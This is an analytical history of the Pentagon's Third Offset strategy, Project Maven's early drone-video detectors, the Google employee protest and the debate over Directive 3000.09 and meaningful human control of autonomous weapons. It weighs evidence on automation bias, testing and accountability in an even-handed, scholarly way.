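Elkus also doubted that the plan would work as an offset, because America's rivals could get the same commercial technology and respond in kind.

The best reply to this second objection came from Work and Paul Scharre, who ran a programme on future warfare at CNAS. Work often pointed out that all the great powers had tanks, radios and aircraft in the 1930s, but Germany combined them into a new way of fighting. In 1940 France had more tanks than Germany, and better-armoured ones, but they had no radios. Scharre told Breaking Defense that anyone can copy software, but training, doctrine and experimentation are much harder to copy. That answers Elkus if the Pentagon is good at changing how it fights. Scharre was not confident that it was. He called America's institutions its main disadvantage and said they moved "at a glacial pace".

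Work had less to say about human limits. In December 2016, at the event recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition* (2016), the journalist Sydney Freedberg mentioned drivers who follow their GPS into lakes and asked how to build decision aids that do not pass on their programmers' biases or the software's defects. Work said that officials debated this all the time. He had asked the Defense Science Board to study how enemies might interfere with AI, and he had told the service chiefs to think about what kind of commander they wanted. He said the military might as well "go automatic" if commanders were only going to obey the machine, so the chiefs should choose people who treated its output as a set of options and then used their own experience.

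This advice is sensible, but it does not answer Freedberg's question. Automation bias affects experts too, and a commander who intends to question the machine may still be unable to see that all the options on the screen depend on the same misread radar track. Work also asked how much testing people should require before they trust a computer, but left the question open.

### The Defense Science Board on trust and testing

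The Defense Science Board (2016) addressed these problems more thoroughly in its *Summer Study on Autonomy*. The Pentagon commissioned the study in November 2014, and the panel finished gathering information in August 2015, so Work could already draw on it in his speeches that winter. The panel relied on briefings and did no experiments of its own. It wanted the Pentagon to adopt autonomy faster and saw trust as central to doing so.

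The panel used "autonomous" more narrowly than Directive 3000.09, the US weapons policy. To the panel, an autonomous system could put together different courses of action and choose between them, based on its understanding of the situation. A system that followed fixed rules was "automated". An air defence battery that fires by itself under fixed rules would therefore be automated in the panel's terms, but autonomous under the directive.

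The panel gave several reasons why people find it hard to trust a machine only as much as it deserves. The machine may have different sensors from its operator and may reason in a way no person would. It may not detect that it is operating outside the conditions it was built for. Its goal may also differ from the operator's. In some airliner accidents of the 1990s, the crew was trying to continue the approach to the runway while the flight computer was trying to abandon it.

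The panel described the sudden handover of control to a human supervisor who is busy with something else as "a major problem throughout the history of automation". Greg Zacharias, then the US Air Force's chief scientist, made the same point in a 2016 briefing for the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), warning that operators of automated systems are slow to notice and diagnose problems. The Pentagon's senior advisers therefore knew about this weakness while Work was making his speeches.

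The panel wanted each machine to explain what it was doing and warn operators when it was near the limits of its competence. Operators were also to be able to predict the machine's next step, intervene in time, and consult a record of its reasoning afterwards. A machine that learned would come with a training history, much like a soldier's service record, and people would rehearse missions with the machine. Much of this did not exist yet. The panel expected to be able to match trust to reliability "under defined conditions" fairly soon, but thought that machines able to understand a person's intent might take much longer.

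The panel also thought that supervision could loosen the restrictions on a machine. A person in the loop would block actions outside the system's design limits, but a person on the loop could allow them to take advantage of an unexpected opportunity. The supervisor would then have the most responsibility in situations where the designers' tests are least useful for predicting how the machine will behave.

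The Defense Science Board called the Pentagon's methods "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts". An ordinary test checks whether a program gives a known correct answer. Software that learns may behave differently after it takes in new data, and there may be no single correct answer to check against. The board recommended running thousands of simulated cases, confirming the extreme ones in live trials, and continuing to test for as long as the system was in service. It also recommended that independent "red teams" play the enemy at every stage. The board suggested starting with logistics software, because experts can easily tell whether a supply plan is good. The advice was practical, but such testing takes time, and the board urged the Pentagon in the same report to move quickly.

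### When a machine may fire

Work often had to deny that he was building killer robots. Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* reports that he told an audience in May 2016 to think of Iron Man, whose suit makes its wearer more powerful, and to forget the Terminator. At the Brookings Institution that December, he said more precisely that the Pentagon could conceive of delegating authority to a machine only where machine speed was critical, such as in cyber defence, electronic warfare and missile defence. He noted that the Navy's Aegis system had had an automatic option since 1986. He said a human would make every offensive decision to use lethal force, and the machine would only carry it out.

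Carter had made a simpler promise in October, saying that a person would always take part in decisions to use force. Automatic missile defence is consistent with that promise only if switching the system on counts as the decision to use force.

Work interpreted his own rule loosely when he answered Freedberg. He told a story about the carrier Lexington, whose air group went looking for the Japanese fleet during the 1944 attack on Saipan. Its commander told the pilots to attack a carrier if they found one, and otherwise to look for a battleship, a heavy cruiser, a destroyer or support ships, in that order. Work said an autonomous weapon could follow the same kind of list. He argued that a human would still be in control, because a human "designates the targets" and sets the priorities.

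But the commander in this story chooses only types of ship, so the weapon would have to find a particular ship, decide what type it was and attack it. A pilot in 1944 who was unsure about a ship could circle and look again, but nobody would be there to correct the weapon if it mistook a civilian tanker for a naval supply ship. Work seems to have regarded this as consistent with his rule about offensive force. If so, the rule allowed the human decision to come hours before the attack and to cover ships that nobody had yet seen.

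### Five assumptions

Work and his colleagues did not set out their assumptions in one place, but their case depended on at least five.

1. A person and a machine together outperform either alone. Scharre (2015), in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, put this most plainly, writing that such teams are "the best in chess and they will be the best in combat".
2. A person can notice the machine's errors in time. Work's ideal commander, who weighs the machine's options against experience, has to be able to do this. The Defense Science Board thought it would be possible only if designers built systems that showed operators when something was wrong.
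3. A person at the decision to use lethal force preserves control. Carter's promise and Work's rule on offensive force both rest on this, although Work's Lexington example needs a person only at the point where somebody writes the list.
4. Responsibility stays with the commander. The Defense Science Board wrote that most autonomous combat systems "will and should" act under a field commander who directly oversees them, and that only humans should be able to change the mission or the rules of engagement. Work took much the same view when he told the service chiefs to choose their commanders carefully.
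5. Rivals will delegate more. Work argued that authoritarian governments see their own people as the weak link and will prefer full automation. He cited Soviet plans for a completely automatic battle network, and a prediction by Valery Gerasimov, the head of Russia's General Staff, that Russia might soon create a fully robotic unit able to fight independently. In 2015 he called this a hypothesis.

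The claim about rivals made the rest of the policy harder to maintain, because if an enemy's machines acted without waiting for a person, American commanders would have a strong reason to let theirs do the same. Work told Freedberg that the United States would have many more restrictions than its authoritarian competitors, and called this "something that we have to watch".

### The money and the end of the label

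In December 2015 Work told his audience to expect $12 billion to $15 billion for Third Offset war games, experiments and demonstrations in the fiscal year 2017 budget. He did not say whether this was for one year or for the Pentagon's usual five-year plan. Five years is more likely, because Carter put the Pentagon's research and development request for fiscal year 2017 at $72 billion, and Work's figure would have been about a fifth of that if it covered a single year. The $72 billion is sometimes mentioned alongside the Third Offset, but it covered all the Pentagon's research and development.

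Some of the money went to offices that looked for quick results. The Strategic Capabilities Office, which Carter had set up in 2012 to find new uses for existing weapons, had a budget that grew from $125 million in 2014 to $530 million in 2016, according to a press report cited by Gentile and colleagues. It worked on swarming drones and adapted an anti-aircraft missile so that it could also hit ships. Another office, the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, bought technology from start-ups. Navy SEALs wanted to protect the first person through a door, who was often wounded or killed, so five engineers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a small drone under a $1.5 million contract that could fly in first, map the room and show where people were. The drone was a useful example of human-machine combat teaming, but it was far from a network that could deter China.

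Work deliberately left the larger choices to the next administration. He told the Brookings Institution in December 2016 that the Pentagon had paid for demonstrations of many technologies without budgeting to sustain them in later years. President Trump's appointees could then pick the ones they liked, but much of the programme would end unless somebody decided to continue it.

The Congressional Research Service noted in December 2017 that the new secretary of defense, James Mattis, had kept Work on until that July but did not use the language of the Third Offset. The name had never been popular. When the host at the Brookings event said he was a fan of it, Work replied that they were the only two. Gentile and colleagues found that Mattis did not seem to disagree with the strategy but had other priorities. The groups that Work had created to promote it wound down during 2017.

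The 2018 National Defense Strategy treated China and Russia as the main competitors and adopted much of the Third Offset's thinking about technology and organisation. Gentile and colleagues counted this as a success. They thought the Third Offset almost certainly contributed to the change but may not have directly caused it, because Chinese and Russian behaviour was pushing officials the same way. They considered it too early to say whether the Third Offset had offset anything. Hasik was more sceptical in 2018, writing that it was still substantially a technology strategy, despite what officials said. That August, the Pentagon made permanent the office that had bought the SEALs' drone and dropped "Experimental" from its name.

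## Project Maven's first years, 2017–2019

About three months before he left the Pentagon, Robert Work set up a small team to use machine learning in a war zone. He created it with a short memo signed on 26 April, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan directed the project, and Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, an intelligence officer, ran it day to day.

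### Work's memo

Work wrote that the Pentagon had to use artificial intelligence more effectively to keep its advantage over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors", and that it needed to "move much faster". But the first task he set was for the war against the Islamic State, a far weaker enemy. The team was to "augment or automate" the analysis of video from small and medium-altitude drones, to reduce analysts' workload and give commanders more usable intelligence.

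Work gave the team three jobs: label data and build or buy algorithms, find enough computing power, and fit the results into existing Pentagon systems in 90-day "sprints". The software would detect objects, classify them and alert analysts. If that went well, the team would move on to other kinds of intelligence. Work wanted the first progress report by 1 May, five days after he signed the memo, and another every month.

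The memo contains no limit on errors, no requirement for a person to check the software's output and no plan for training analysts. Its use of the word "automate" left room for analysis without a person. Work did put Pentagon lawyers on the steering group and send a copy to the head of operational testing. But he set dates only for progress reports and not for a test, even though the Defense Science Board had warned the year before that the Pentagon's methods for testing software that learns were inadequate.

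Maven put two of the Third Offset's building blocks into practice: learning machines and human-machine collaboration. Robert Work later listed it among the strategy's near-term efforts in *An extract from the chapter AI, Autonomy, and the Third Offset Strategy*, describing these efforts as human-supervised systems with narrow tasks. He wrote that the strategy's framers expected such systems to make mistakes, and would accept those mistakes if the machines decided faster than people and no worse. Applying that standard requires measuring the error rates of both the machines and the people.

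The project also had a more practical origin. In 2016 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, watched live drone video in Baghdad and asked who was analysing it. Nobody was, according to the Modern War Institute's *Big Data at War*, by Richard Shultz and General Richard Clarke, then head of US Special Operations Command. That October, Pentagon intelligence officials formed a working group, which visited technology companies and recommended commercial image-recognition software. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's history of Maven, reports that a start-up built a demonstration for $120,000 that put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. Work was impressed and asked for a full proposal.

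The Third Offset therefore gave Maven a powerful sponsor and a sense of urgency, but the Pentagon would have had too much drone video even without the strategy. Shanahan made little use of the strategy's name. "This is not a case where we're going to offset somebody," he said in November 2017, in OTH's *Interview with Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan Part 1* (2018). He thought rivals would offset the United States if it did nothing. But he shared Work's enthusiasm for Kasparov and the lessons of chess.

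### From drone video to a box on the screen

Allen (2017) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that a team of analysts working around the clock could study only a fraction of the data from one drone. Much of the job was counting cars and people and typing the totals into a spreadsheet. Nobody ever looked at most of the data. Shanahan told a conference that hiring 1,000 more analysts was neither realistic nor affordable, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017).

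Maven's process began with people labelling the objects in archived drone footage. Allen put the first training sets at more than 150,000 images, and the team hoped to have a million by the end of January 2018. Some of the labellers were airmen waiting for their security clearances. The footage was held in separate classified stores, so the team posted hard drives to military units, which filled them and sent them to Tampa, Florida. At any time, 50 or more drives were in circulation.

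Developers then used the labelled images to train a detector. Cukor said the team would start with 38 classes of object, chosen mainly for the fight against the Islamic State, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. The detector is a neural network, which learns from labelled examples instead of following written rules for what a truck looks like. It predicts where the objects in an image are and which class each belongs to. A training program compares these predictions with the human labels, adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Four start-ups each built a different detector from the same data. Shanahan said a big internet company was working on the harder problem of video from Gorgon Stare, a set of cameras that can film a whole town. He did not name the company,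 but it was almost certainly Google, whose employees later described much the same task.

The detector examines each frame of new video separately. For each object it finds, it produces a box, a class and a confidence score, which the analyst sees on top of the video. A Navy and Marine Corps program called Minotaur then works out where the object is on the ground and puts it on a map. Analysts previously did this by hand.

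The last step was retraining the detector. Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, Maven's deputy chief, described the process at a conference in May 2018, C4ISRNET reported. If the detector marked a palm tree as a person, the analyst could press a button labelled "train AI", which saved the frames before and after the mistake. Labellers corrected them, developers retrained the detector, and a new version could reach the field in about a day. This works well for mistakes that analysts notice, but it does not catch cases where both the detector and the analyst miss a person.

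### False alarms, misses and unfamiliar ground

Floyd said that analysts could set the minimum confidence score an object needed before the detector showed them a box around it. Some might set it at 80 percent, while others might go down to 20 percent to see things they would otherwise overlook.

Suppose a video shows 100 people and several hundred bushes that look a little like people from above. At the 80 percent setting, the detector might box 50 of the people and five bushes, leaving the analyst to find the other 50 people without help. At 20 percent, it might box 90 people and 200 bushes, so the analyst would have to dismiss more than two false alarms for every person it found. Better training can reduce both kinds of error, but changing the setting reduces one only by increasing the other.

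A single accuracy figure can hide how many people a detector misses. If a video contains 100 people and the detector draws 50 boxes, 40 of which contain people, then 80 percent of its boxes are right, but it has missed 60 people.

Detectors perform worse in unfamiliar places because they rely on whatever distinguished the objects in their training images, including the background. A person stands out differently against pale, dusty ground than against green jungle. Detectors with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan had only a 30 percent rate in the Philippines, according to The Economist's *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book. Snow caused similar trouble in Ukraine in 2022. The team had trained its first detectors on video from the Middle East, but Shanahan said the place where it deployed them had more scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals. He thought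 the first five days at a new site were essential for retraining, though that is also when analysts know least about which mistakes to expect.

### The first deployments

Maven's software was in use by December 2017, as Cukor had promised. Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reported that a few days into the trial, the software identified people, cars and types of building correctly about 60 percent of the time. After a little over a week and six updates, the figure was about 80 percent. Government Executive placed the trial in the Middle East. Floyd later said the first deployment was in Africa, but he also said the team had retrained the detector six times in five days, so the two accounts probably describe the same trial.

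Manson found that Project Maven's first site was in Somalia. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the team chose it partly because a failure there would not "ruffle so many feathers" and partly because a team member knew a commander there. The armed services had been slow to cooperate. The detector worked badly with the site's existing computers. Its boxes flickered on and off because it processed each frame separately, and it marked so many things that the analysts found it distracting and soon stopped using it.

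Users also described the software's accuracy less favorably than officials did. Shultz and Clarke put it at around 50 percent early on, with many false detections, and said the software had trouble telling men, women and children apart. Clarke's command was Maven's main partner and he strongly supported the project, which makes these criticisms more credible. Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, reported that more than half the detections were wrong even after the software had begun to prove useful. These figures may come from different weeks or measure different things. Officials did not explain whether their 80 percent was the share of the software's boxes that were correct or the share of objects it found.

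The team responded by sending someone who understood drone analysis to work alongside the analysts. They tried different displays, such as marking a person with a box or with a coloured blob, which could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. The software then had its first clear success when it found someone hiding in bushes during a live raid before any analyst did. Team members who had doubted the project began to change their minds.

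In another case, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view as US forces were about to launch a drone strike. The Economist's reviewer wrote that when the team tested Maven on the same video, it found the shepherd in less than a second. This is good evidence that a detector can catch what a tired person misses. But it is one video, and the team could have chosen it because the software did well. The test also doesn't show how many rocks and bushes the software would mark as people during an ordinary shift.

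By the end of 2018 Maven had reached more than 60 sites, including at least eight in Afghanistan, where it mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. Cukor knew it was unreliable, but he argued that using AI in real wars before it was ready was the only way to improve it and to teach a new generation of troops to use it, according to Manson (2026), in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*. His argument has some merit, because a detector needs images from the place where it will work. Manson also told NPR, in *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), that the team did not let the first detectors direct operations. But early fielding is a poor substitute for the simulated trials and hostile testing the Defense Science Board had recommended, because it mainly reveals errors that somebody happens to catch.

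Within weeks of the first deployment, Allen called the project a "frankly incredible success" and reported strong praise from its users. The published evidence did not justify that confidence. It consisted of the 60 and 80 percent figures, the number of updates, the size of the training sets and a cost of about $70 million. Officials did not report false alarms and misses separately or give results for each class of object, although mistaking a car for a truck matters much less than failing to see a child. Cukor had said he hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, but he and his colleagues published no comparison of analysts with and without the software. Maven became harder to assess after 2018 because the Pentagon exempted it from freedom-of-information requests, and its budget is classified.

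The analysts in Somalia had ignored the software because of its false alarms, as earlier research predicted. As the software improved, the opposite mistake of trusting it too much became more likely. Shanahan expected that for the first months analysts would keep staring at the screen even though the software was already tracking everything perfectly well, which he called "the worst of both worlds". He looked forward to the day they stopped, but analysts who stop watching can no longer catch what the software misses.

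### Assisting analysts and choosing targets

Officials said repeatedly that Maven would help analysts, not replace them. Cukor said in July 2017 that AI "will not be selecting a target" in combat any time soon. Shanahan avoided the word "automate", which Work had used in the memo, because he worried that decision makers would take analysts away too early. The officials' description was accurate at the time, because the software drew boxes and people made every judgement about what the boxes meant.

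It was a less complete account of the software's purpose. In the same interview, Shanahan said that placing objects on a map "will allow for targeting and other operational activities", and he listed targeting among the team's next jobs. Manson concluded that Cukor and his backers had intended to use AI for targeting from the start. She explained in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, that Cukor had imagined a white dot that a user could click to get a coordinate and attack it. Work told her that he had always seen AI as a way to achieve autonomy, including a system that would find targets and match them with weapons.

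Cukor and Work told Manson this years later, when Maven had become a well-known targeting system and they had some reason to claim foresight. Shanahan's remarks are better evidence because he made them before the first deployment. Some early users in special operations wanted the same thing and asked for a way to click on a dot and create an identification number for a possible target.

A detector can also influence a strike without recommending one. Breaking Defense raised this problem in its report on Work's memo, noting that whoever prepares the information for a boss often makes much of the decision. Suppose analysts are watching a house before a strike, and the software draws boxes around two people in the yard but misses a third under a tree. The boxes make little difference if the analysts still search the whole picture, but if each analyst now has three videos to watch, they will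 probably look mainly at the boxes, and the commander will hear that two people are in the yard.

In that case the software has already affected the decision, because the analysts treated an empty part of the screen as if somebody had checked it. The students in Skitka's experiment had trusted an automated aid in much the same way when it gave no alert. Some of Maven's early successes depended on the same kind of trust. Manson told NPR that the software sometimes spotted Marines in a battle quickly enough for US forces to account for them before calling in a missile on the enemy; this protects the Marines only if the count is right.

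Allen recognised in 2017 that the stakes depended on what analysts were trying to learn from the video. The Pentagon's advisers had told it to begin with a problem where no lives were at stake, such as counting cars. But analysts use the same video to judge whether someone is taking a direct part in hostilities and may therefore be a lawful target. They cannot tell this from a box marked "person", though the box may determine whom they spend their time watching.

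### The Google dispute

Cukor wanted to work with Google more than with any other company. He hoped it would supply detectors and build what Manson called "a kind of Google Earth for war", a map showing everything the software had found. In March 2018 the technology site Gizmodo revealed Google's involvement, which had already caused arguments among Google employees. The company said its technology was for "non-offensive uses only".

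In April, employees published a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. It had more than 3,100 signatures, according to The New York Times' *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*. Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* reproduced it in full. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," the employees wrote. They asked Pichai to cancel the project and to promise that Google would never build "warfare technology".

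Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The employees replied that this ruled out only a few direct uses, and that once the military had the software, it could easily use it to help with those tasks. They also argued that Google could not hand moral responsibility for its technology to others, and that the contract would damage its reputation and make it harder to hire talent.

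More than 1,000 researchers signed the *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*, organised by ICRAC, a group that campaigns for limits on military robots. They were concerned about strikes on people whom US forces had identified only from patterns of behaviour seen in long-range surveillance, and argued that more accurate image recognition would not make such strikes acceptable. They also predicted that once commanders saw the software as reliable, they would be tempted to reduce or remove human review. The researchers were predicting automation bias in institutions as well as individuals, and in 2018 there was not yet a record to test this against.

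By May nearly a dozen employees had resigned. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and in June it published AI principles. It promised not to develop weapons designed mainly to injure people, or surveillance technology that violated international norms, but it did not rule out other work with the military. C4ISRNET's *Targeting the future of the DoD's controversial Project Maven initiative* argued that only the ban on weapons was firm, because the other limits depended on how Google interpreted international norms and described a particular job. The same image-recognition software could help a patrol avoid an ambush or help plan an attack on a camp.

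Captain Sean Heritage, then acting head of the Pentagon's technology-buying office in Silicon Valley, defended Maven as "focused on minimizing collateral damage", which he called good. General Mike Holmes, the head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, said fears of machines hunting people were very premature, and that the United States needed such tools to compete with its strongest rivals without going to war. Work complained that Google seemed to have less trouble contributing to AI in China.

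Work's charge of inconsistency does not answer the employees' objection that they would be helping to kill people. Heritage's argument does, because better detection could save civilians, as the shepherd's case suggests. But it requires evidence that strikes using Maven killed fewer civilians, and the Pentagon had not published any. One Google engineer who opposed the contract told Manson that people always said AI would save lives but never really specified how. A member of the Maven team later blamed resistance at Google for the deaths of ten civilians in a 2021 US drone strike in Kabul, arguing that the delay had kept AI off the drone's video. Nobody can test that claim, and software that finds people faster does not determine whether they are dangerous.

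The employees were right about how the military could use the technology. According to The Economist's review, US forces used Maven in 2019 during the operation to kill Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State. Despite the protest, Google's algorithms supported Maven in Afghanistan until the contract ended. Another company then maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped the work. Google dropped its promise on weapons and surveillance in 2025.

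Cukor turned to Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software he had used in Afghanistan, to build his map. Palantir's prototype became the Maven Smart System.

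## Rules on human judgment and the demand for meaningful human control, 2012–2022

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons on 21 November 2012, more than four years before Project Maven began in April 2017. It was the first such policy in the world, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). Campaigners soon asked for a stricter standard, and the two sides argued about it at the United Nations for years.

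### What the 2012 directive required

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), aims to prevent "unintended engagements", in which a weapon damages people or objects that its operators did not mean to attack. It lists software errors, jamming and human error among the possible causes, and lists "human-machine interaction failures" separately, evidently in recognition that a person and a machine can fail as a pair.

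The directive's main rule requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". The rule also covers only what the design allows people to do, so it does not ensure that they actually exercise judgment. A separate rule requires anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon to do so with "appropriate care" and in line with the law of war.

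The directive classifies a weapon largely by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, rank them and time the shot, as long as an operator decides which ones to attack. It may also lock on after launch if troops use it in a way that makes its sensor likely to detect only the chosen target. The operator can choose "specific target groups", but the directive does not define how specific a group must be. In Robert Work's story about the carrier Lexington, the pilots had a list of ship types to attack. A weapon with the same list would probably count as autonomous, but a lawyer could argue that "enemy carriers in this area" is a specific group.

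The strictest part of the directive is a senior review, in which three officials (the Pentagon's heads of policy and acquisition, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff) must approve certain weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, they review the design and test plans. The weapon must stop or request instructions if it cannot finish an attack in the time its commander intended. Before fielding, the displays, doctrine and training must have "demonstrated the capability" to let people exercise appropriate judgment. Lawyers also review the weapon at both stages.

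Three groups of weapons skip this review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons. If one of these is on an uncrewed vehicle or aircraft and loses its radio link, it must not choose new targets by itself.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle against attacks that are very fast or very numerous. They must not select humans as targets.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming.

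The exemption for base defence covers a Patriot battery in automatic mode. This is reasonable because nobody can approve each shot against a salvo of missiles, but it also means that a kind of weapon with a record of shooting down friendly aircraft did not need the extra review. The directive does not specify whether its ban on selecting humans as targets protects the crew of an aircraft that the computer has mistaken for a missile.

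The deputy secretary of defense could also waive all of the senior review except the legal part if the military need was urgent. Robert Work held this power for most of the Third Offset.

Exempt weapons must still meet other requirements. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and must repeat safety tests after the software changes. Displays must be "readily understandable to trained operators", show what the system is doing, and give clear steps for switching its functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have learned the system's capabilities.

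These rules address the training gaps behind the Patriot accidents of 2003. But the directive gives no figure for how many of a machine's mistakes an operator should be able to catch, and it does not mention automation bias. The Pentagon's methods were also not yet adequate for the rigorous testing the directive required of software that learns, as the Defense Science Board's 2016 study showed.

The directive also applies only to weapon systems, so it covers software that points out possible targets only when that software is part of a weapon. Maven's first detectors drew boxes on an analyst's screen, often over video from unarmed drones, which the directive excludes. The detectors appear to have fallen outside the rules, even though analysts could use the boxes to prepare a strike.

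### A standard older than the strategy

The directive predates the launch of the Third Offset by two years. Before it was written, a Pentagon working group studied how the department had used autonomy in weapons and what it had learned, according to the United States' paper for the UN talks, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018). The standard therefore came from experience with existing weapons rather than from Work's plans for new ones.

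The Third Offset's leaders left the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) in place. Carter did not replace the directive when he became secretary of defense in 2015. An amended version, which appeared on 8 May 2017, twelve days after Work signed the Maven memo, kept the same standard of human judgment.

Work's rule that people decide on attacks while machines may take over in defence followed the pattern of the exemptions. It was stricter than the directive, which allows autonomous weapons for attack if three officials approve them. Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, read this as a presumption that the United States would develop such weapons. Michael Meier (2016), speaking for the US delegation in Geneva, disagreed, stating in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* that the directive "neither encourages nor prohibits" them.

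Later that year, Carter and Work promised that a human would take part in every decision to use lethal force, or at least every offensive one. This went beyond what their own policy required, so a later administration could drop the promise without changing the directive.

### Article 36 and control over each attack

Article 36, a British non-profit that campaigns on weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It addressed its 2013 paper *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* to governments meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty that became the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons.

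The group thought no government would defend a weapon that roamed freely and killed people without reporting back. Its more useful example was a person who is in the loop but controls very little, because they press a "fire button" whenever a light comes on and have no other information.

Its other example was a real weapon, the SMArt 155 artillery shell. A commander chooses an area and fires the shell, whose sensors search it for something like the heat of a tank's engine. The shell attacks the first object that matches. A tractor or a school bus might also match, and the commander cannot correct the shell after launch. But the area is limited and the search is short, so the commander can find out beforehand what else is there. In Article 36's view, control over such a weapon weakens as the area grows and the search gets longer, because more can happen that the commander did not foresee.

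In 2014 the group Article 36 asked governments to make meaningful human control an explicit legal requirement (Article 36, 2014), and it later explained why the requirement should apply to every attack (Article 36, 2016). Under the law of war, the people who plan or decide on an attack must verify the target, weigh the likely harm to civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be wrong. A machine cannot take over these duties, because only people have obligations under the law. If a weapon can move from one target to the next by itself, as in Work's Lexington example, its users may start to treat a whole operation as a single attack and make one legal judgment for all of it.

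Article 36 proposed four elements of control:

1. The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent enough for its users to understand.
2. The user has accurate information about the aim of the attack, the technology and the surroundings.
3. A person makes a timely judgment, and can intervene if the weapon operates for long.
4. Somebody is accountable, including the people who build and maintain the system as well as the commander.

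The group gave no minimum for any of these. It described "meaningful" as a word that marks a space for negotiation, which was honest but left governments to do most of the defining. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that human control could apply to the weapon, its critical functions or the individual attack, which was what Article 36 meant.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to supply the missing definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They began with John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for their actions only if their way of deciding responds to good reasons and is really their own. Somebody on a powerful drug may fail the first condition, and somebody who has been brainwashed may fail the second. Santoni de Sio and van den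 Hoven adapted both conditions to people and machines acting together.

They called the first condition tracking. The whole system, including its operators, has to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation. If a commander wants to spare children, the system must behave differently when children are present, and it must do so reliably in a wide range of circumstances, not by luck. Their example was a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well, but researchers found that it relied on the snow behind the wolves, so it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. Maven's detectors may have had a similar weakness.

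The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven described a case in which programmers know a weapon's limits but think the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Nobody meets both requirements, which leaves a "responsibility gap". The Army's use of Patriot before 2003 looks much like this, because the testers' warnings never reached the crews.

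Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven held that a weapon could be under control without a person approving each attack shortly before it happened, if its commander used it only where it would reliably do what the commander intended. They doubted that commanders had enough training to judge this. They cited Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, who had listed what a general would need to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether it could comply with the law in that particular place and whether an enemy could take it over.

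Their account also implies that a commander who knows a weapon cannot spare civilians, and uses it anyway, has meaningful control over it, a conclusion campaigners may not like. The attack is a crime because the commander controlled the weapon. Meaningful human control can therefore help identify who is responsible for an attack without making the attack lawful.

### The American objections

Meier told the Geneva meeting in 2016 that "meaningful human control" was subjective and hard to understand. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment" because people affect a weapon throughout its design, testing and use, not only when it is fired.

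The complaint about vagueness applies to both phrases. Article 36 replied that "appropriate" would be just as vague until somebody defined it, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the same unclear wording when it revised the directive that year. The US delegation regarded the vagueness as useful, and its 2018 paper called "appropriate" a flexible term because a gun that shoots down missiles at close range needs less human involvement than other weapons. That is reasonable, but the Pentagon decides for itself what is appropriate, so outsiders have little basis for showing that it has broken the rule.

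The delegation's best argument was that control differs from judgment. An operator may control every part of a weapon and still approve strikes by reflex. Automation can also improve human decisions by giving people more time to understand what is happening, and it sometimes prevents accidents by taking control away. The US Air Force has a system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. The argument is a strong objection to measuring control by how much people do by hand, but a weaker one to Article 36, which had made nearly the same point five years earlier with the example of a person pressing a button without thinking.

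The US delegation and Article 36 also both used the SMArt 155 shell as an example. The delegation argued that people who fire a shell that picks out a tank by itself have not delegated the decision, because the shell does what they intended. Article 36 could accept this if the shell searched a small area for a short time. In practice, they disagreed about weapons that search larger areas for longer. The United States did not want an international limit on these weapons because it thought new technology would soon make any fixed standard obsolete.

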